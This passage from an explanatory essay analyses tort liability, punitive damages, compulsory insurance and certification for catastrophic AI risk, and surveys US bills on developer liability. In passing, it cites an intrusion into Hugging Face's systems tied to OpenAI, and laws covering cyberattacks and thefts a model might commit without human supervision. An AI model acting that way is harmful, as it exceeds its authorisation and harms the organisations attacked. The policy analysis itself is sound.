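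Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because developers receive only part of the benefit of their models but would have to pay for all the harm. A model that finds flaws in software might help a thousand companies repair their systems and also help one criminal attack a hospital. A developer facing strict liability for the attack might remove the ability. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the beneficial uses. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to remove that ability. The government would have to pay for specific uses of specific abilities, which would be very hard to administer.

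Weil could propose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts would then have to decide where ordinary programming help ends and dangerous hacking ability begins. Courts have also usually applied this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. An ability also becomes harder to call abnormal as more developers offer it.

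Negligence also has an advantage over strict liability when a company cannot pay for the whole harm. In the earlier example, the $200 million precaution halved the developer's expected damages. If courts accept the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes those damages. For a developer with $965 billion and a 30% chance of losing a case if it omits the precaution, the saving rises from $145 million to about $290 million. That exceeds the precaution's cost, so the developer takes it. Shavell showed that this makes the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability.

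Ramakrishnan illustrates the extent of this advantage with a developer that has $5 billion, could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and must choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns add each programme's cost to the developer's expected damages, assuming that victims can always prove their case.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme |
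|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

The developer chooses the basic programme under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence. But the comprehensive programme is best for society, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. If courts required it, the developer would go back to the basic programme and accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy, an expected loss of only $60 million. It would adopt the comprehensive programme under a negligence rule only if it owned at least $30 billion, and under strict liability only if it owned at least $37.5 billion.

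Some economists dispute that negligence always has this advantage. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue that negligence can produce less care than strict liability, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches a similar result when care costs money, whereas Shavell had treated care as effort. If a company spends money on care and then goes bankrupt, part of that money would otherwise have gone to its victims, so care effectively costs the company less than the amount it spends. This discount is tiny for rare disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance of bankruptcy would take at most $200,000 off the cost of a $200 million precaution.

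A negligence rule may also give a company's lawyers more influence inside the company than strict liability would. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a general counsel can tell the company's leaders that following the best safety practices might save it from bankruptcy. Under strict liability, the same practices would still lower the chance of an accident, but they would not be a defence if one happened.

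### Punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still have the money. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages when a model causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The award would reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took, even if its conduct was not malicious or reckless.

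Suppose there would be 100 smaller incidents, each doing $10 million of damage, for every $1 trillion catastrophe of a certain kind. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected number of smaller incidents is 0.1. With punitive damages of $10 billion per smaller incident, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. A company with $50 billion could pay such an award. If a $200 million precaution halved both risks, it would reduce the developer's expected liability by $500 million, compared with $7.5 million under ordinary liability. If victims could prove only 30% of the incidents, the award would have to rise to about $33 billion to have the same effect.

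A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred, which would put the award in this example anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. A rough estimate might still be better than leaving the risk out of the award, but a company would find its expected liability very hard to predict.

The US Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The punitive damages in the example are 1,000 times the compensation. A legislature could instead set fixed penalties for near misses, but these would raise some of the same questions of fairness if the developer had taken reasonable care.

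The proposal also works only if smaller incidents come first and become public. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face's systems was a warning of this kind. But if each notice OpenAI later sent to other organisations could have led to a $10 billion claim, the company would have had a much stronger reason to keep quiet. Weil's proposal would therefore probably also require compulsory reporting and heavy penalties for hiding incidents.

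### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Few companies voluntarily insure themselves against damages they could never pay. In Shavell's example, a defendant with $30,000 in assets who bought $100,000 of liability coverage would spend 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. Governments can require coverage, as most American states do for drivers.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes liability rules for AI developers modelled on those for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for events that cause, or could easily have caused, a catastrophe. Only the developer would be liable, which would avoid disputes over who should pay, and the law would cap the amount. Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay to what their assets can cover, so Trout would set the legal cap well above their assets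 and require them to insure up to it.

American nuclear operators have worked under such a system since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and together they now have about $16 billion of cover for a single accident. Their insurers send specialised engineers to inspect the plants. Operators that belong to the industry's own mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. In one case the institute told a company's board and the nuclear regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and two senior executives lost their jobs.

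AI insurers would have much less information for estimating risk than nuclear insurers have, because engineers can model how a reactor fails, while researchers cannot yet do this reliably for a large AI model. The possible losses may also be too large for insurers to cover. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, according to Trout, so the $1 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example would use up nearly all of it. Insurers are already excluding some much smaller AI risks from business policies.

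Lower premiums alone would not make the $200 million precaution worthwhile either. If liability were certain, halving the risk would reduce a fair premium by $10 million on a $20 billion policy, and by $100 million with a $200 billion cap, the level above which Trout doubts that developers would take more care. To get the developer to take the precaution, the insurer would have to make it a condition of cover. If insurance were compulsory, a developer that refused could not operate, so the insurer would have something close to a regulator's power.

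That power is useful only if the insurer can check what the developer does. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot observe how well the company trains its staff, the company may train them less than it would without insurance, because its own $200 million is no longer at stake. An AI insurer could easily confirm that a developer had installed a filter, but would find it much harder to judge whether researchers had looked seriously for dangers that might delay a launch.

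The government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) compares this approach with compulsory insurance. Trout notes that a minimum may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be. However, a minimum would exclude even a careful small developer that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case, and would leave only a few very large companies in the market.

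Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the subject, now favours a narrow insurance requirement. It would cover only catastrophes, encourage a specialised insurer or a mutual owned by the developers, and prevent a developer from meeting it through its own captive insurer. A single insurer could pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone because any developer could use the results. A mutual might also make developers watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' mistakes.

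### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, would give developers less liability in return for more supervision. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that governments authorise private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

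If lawsuits give developers little reason to prevent a catastrophe, society would lose little deterrence by giving them up, and would gain an inspection before anyone is hurt. Juries would also no longer have to decide highly technical questions. But developers who expect to pay little in lawsuits have less reason to seek certification in exchange for protection from them. In the earlier example, the developer with $50 billion and a 30% chance of liability expects to pay $15 million for the catastrophe, while the one with $965 billion expects to pay about $290 million. If certification cost $100 million, only the richer developer would seek it to avoid liability for the catastrophe. The poorer one might seek it to avoid more ordinary lawsuits, but then the victims of ordinary misuse would lose their right to compensation.

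Private certifiers might also compete for business by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a careless certifier's authority, and its clients would then lose their protection. That gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation, but it helps less if a catastrophe is the first evidence that the certifier was lenient.

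Ramakrishnan accepts that liability alone is inadequate, but would add government or independent oversight and keep negligence claims. Victims could still sue a developer that misled its inspectors or met a standard that was plainly too weak.

### What the liability bills suggest about companies' expectations

Developers rarely disclose how much they expect a catastrophe to cost them in court, but their positions on legislation give some indication. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

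OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate such risks. Anthropic first asked the legislature to focus on penalties for companies that caused a catastrophe, and to let the quality of a company's safety plan affect its liability. It wanted the bill to rely more on the expectation of liability and less on the state's power to intervene before any harm. After the legislature made many of the changes Anthropic had requested, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

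An Illinois bill introduced in 2026 would do nearly the opposite. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion of property damage, as long as the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic opposed it, objecting to an exemption from liability in return for transparency. A careless developer could avoid liability for a catastrophe by publishing those reports, but would remain liable for carelessly causing a smaller accident.

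OpenAI's support suggests that it considers such claims possible, since a company certain it could never lose one would gain little from the protection. It does not show that OpenAI expects to pay much. Supporting a bill is cheap, and even a developer with an expected liability of $15 million could justify spending $1 million on lobbying that had a 10% chance of removing that liability. OpenAI also supported the bill because it wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic's opposition is ambiguous too, and may reflect confidence in its own precautions, concern for the public, or a wish to be seen as the more responsible company.

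Proposals in Congress also differ on whether to expand or limit developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers. The RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about those models. The bipartisan Senate proposal that followed the Hugging Face intrusion would add civil and criminal liability.

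Most of the liability laws and bills that Ramakrishnan lists respond to injuries that chatbots have allegedly caused. California has given people a right to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and lawmakers in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights for children. For catastrophic risk, California and New York have instead required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These rules cover cyberattacks and thefts that a model might commit without human supervision. A developer can therefore learn from these laws who might sue it over a chatbot's conversation with a teenager, and roughly for what, but for a catastrophe it can learn mainly which documents the state expects.
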